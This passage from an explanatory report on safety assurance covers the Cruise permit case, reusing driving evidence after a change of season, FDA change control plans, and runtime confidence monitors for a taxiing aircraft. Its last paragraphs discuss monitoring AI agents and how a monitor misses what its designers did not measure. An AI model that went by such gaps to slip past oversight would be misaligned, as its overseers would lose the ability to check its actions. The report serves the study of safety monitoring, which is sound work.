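The DMV gave both reasons at once, so the case does not establish whether Cruise would have lost its permits for the crash alone. Two months earlier, after other collisions, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise changed the software that had caused the car to pull over, but a software update could not fix the other problem, the DMV's dependence on Cruise to tell it what its cars had done.

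Incomplete reports weaken a good safety record as well as a bad one. If a company leaves out half of its mishaps at random, ten months without a reported mishap are only as informative as five months of complete reports. If it leaves out the worst ones, those ten months may be much less informative. Approvers should make full disclosure a condition of approval from the start, and an approver who discovers a misleading report has to reconsider the company's earlier evidence.

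### How much old evidence survives a change

Updating a system's software or deploying the system in a new city also makes its existing safety record weaker evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions were identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. It is difficult to decide how much less the old evidence should count after a change.

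Salako and colleagues start with how confident the assessor is that the changed system is no worse than the old one. The assessor might be confident because developers have fixed a known bug or added an independent monitor that can stop the system. Neither makes the claim certain, because a fix can introduce a new bug. They suggest estimating the doubt from how often similar changes have made things worse. Waymo's repeated troubles with closed lanes would be relevant evidence.

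In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through the example of a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor wants confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of events on the road. They found that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 in summer.

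The result needs several assumptions:

- The car and its software stay the same.
- Failures are independent, with a constant probability in each season, and none has occurred.
- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

The last belief rests partly on an estimate that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The 90% is a judgement and was not calculated from these figures.

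A pessimistic prior that meets all these conditions shows why the winter record is such weak evidence. In this example, the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of a clean record in both seasons | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both seasons | 70% | 88.7% | 62.1% |
| Perfect in winter, bad in summer | 10% | 81.9% | 8.2% |
| Always fails in winter, good in summer | 10% | 0% | 0% |
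| Bad in both seasons | 10% | 30.1% | 3.0% |

"Good" here means a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and "bad" means just over 1 in 1,000. The car is good in summer in the first and third rows, so confidence that it is good in summer is 62.1% divided by the total of 73.3%, or 84.7%. With the 200 summer scenarios alone, it would be 82.7%. The winter record makes it much less likely that the car is bad in both seasons, but it is no evidence against the car being bad only in summer. With this prior, even unlimited winter driving could not raise confidence above about 86%.

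With summer driving alone, the car would need about 160 more scenarios to go from 82.7% to 84.7% confidence, fairly close to the published 120. However, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report confidence of 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with it, and present these figures as guaranteed minimums without including the proof. The prior in the table meets their stated conditions but gives lower figures, so an approver should not rely on those two percentages.

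The method also can't help a company that wants to move somewhere harder, such as from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow, because nobody could claim that the new conditions are no worse. The paper leaves software updates to future work, although they are the more important case for a system that changes every few weeks.

### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022.

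The FDA asks the maker to use the plan to describe each change, set out the methods for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. For a clot-finding tool, the plan might allow retraining on more venous scans, where the Dublin tool did worst. In the protocol, the maker would state where the new scans come from, which data it keeps back for testing, and what the new version must achieve. The new version might have to find more clots on venous scans without finding fewer on arterial ones or raising more false alarms. If a version fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

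A change outside the plan generally needs the usual regulatory assessment and may need a new application. For example, a manufacturer could not use a retraining plan to turn a tool that provides a second check on scans into one that clears them without a radiologist, because that would change the tool's intended use.

The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Plans are voluntary. With a plan, the approver does its work earlier, when it can judge the test but not the results, so the details of the test matter a great deal. If each bad update has an independent 5% chance of passing, a maker that tries ten has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore require a record of failed attempts, and fresh test data after the existing data has been used repeatedly.

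An update could pass the maker's tests and still perform worse at a particular hospital, so the hospital needs to know when the version changes to compare its own results before and after.

### Updating confidence while a system runs

Withdrawal conditions usually work over months, but some systems have to respond within seconds. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an early attempt at this faster response for an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steered. The assurance claim was that the aircraft stayed within 2 metres of the centreline.

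A second, simpler model, a Bayesian network, calculated the probability that the claim was true from the camera image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's recent position and a check for unfamiliar images. It also predicted the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the system treated the claim as false. The aircraft used the result to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

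Asaadi and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The table shows results for a neural network trained only in clear weather and tested under different conditions.

| Test conditions | Share of limit violations that the neural network recognised | Share that the second model recognised | False alarms from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

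The neural network was badly wrong in the overcast test, and the second model nearly always detected the errors. But it also raised an alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was safely within the limit. The engineers had chosen the 30% threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. The tests covered only taxiing at constant speed and did not include obstacles. The researchers also did not settle how to show that the second model's software was itself reliable.

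They thought people, rather than the aircraft itself, should revise the safety case between missions, using the measurements. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) develops this part, again using the taxiing aircraft. It links measurements from operation to the risk estimates in the safety case, so the estimated risk rises when a barrier fails more often than expected. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for general-purpose models, with automatic alerts when new evidence affects a claim.

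Measurements are easier to define for an aircraft on a runway than for a chatbot or an AI agent. The aircraft's designers could state the safety claim as a distance and check it against the true position in the simulator. Developers of chatbots and agents often have no comparable measure of whether the last action was safe. A monitor can also miss whatever its designers did not think to measure. If it measured only a car's distance from the lane markings, it could give a high confidence score while the car drove through a closed construction zone.
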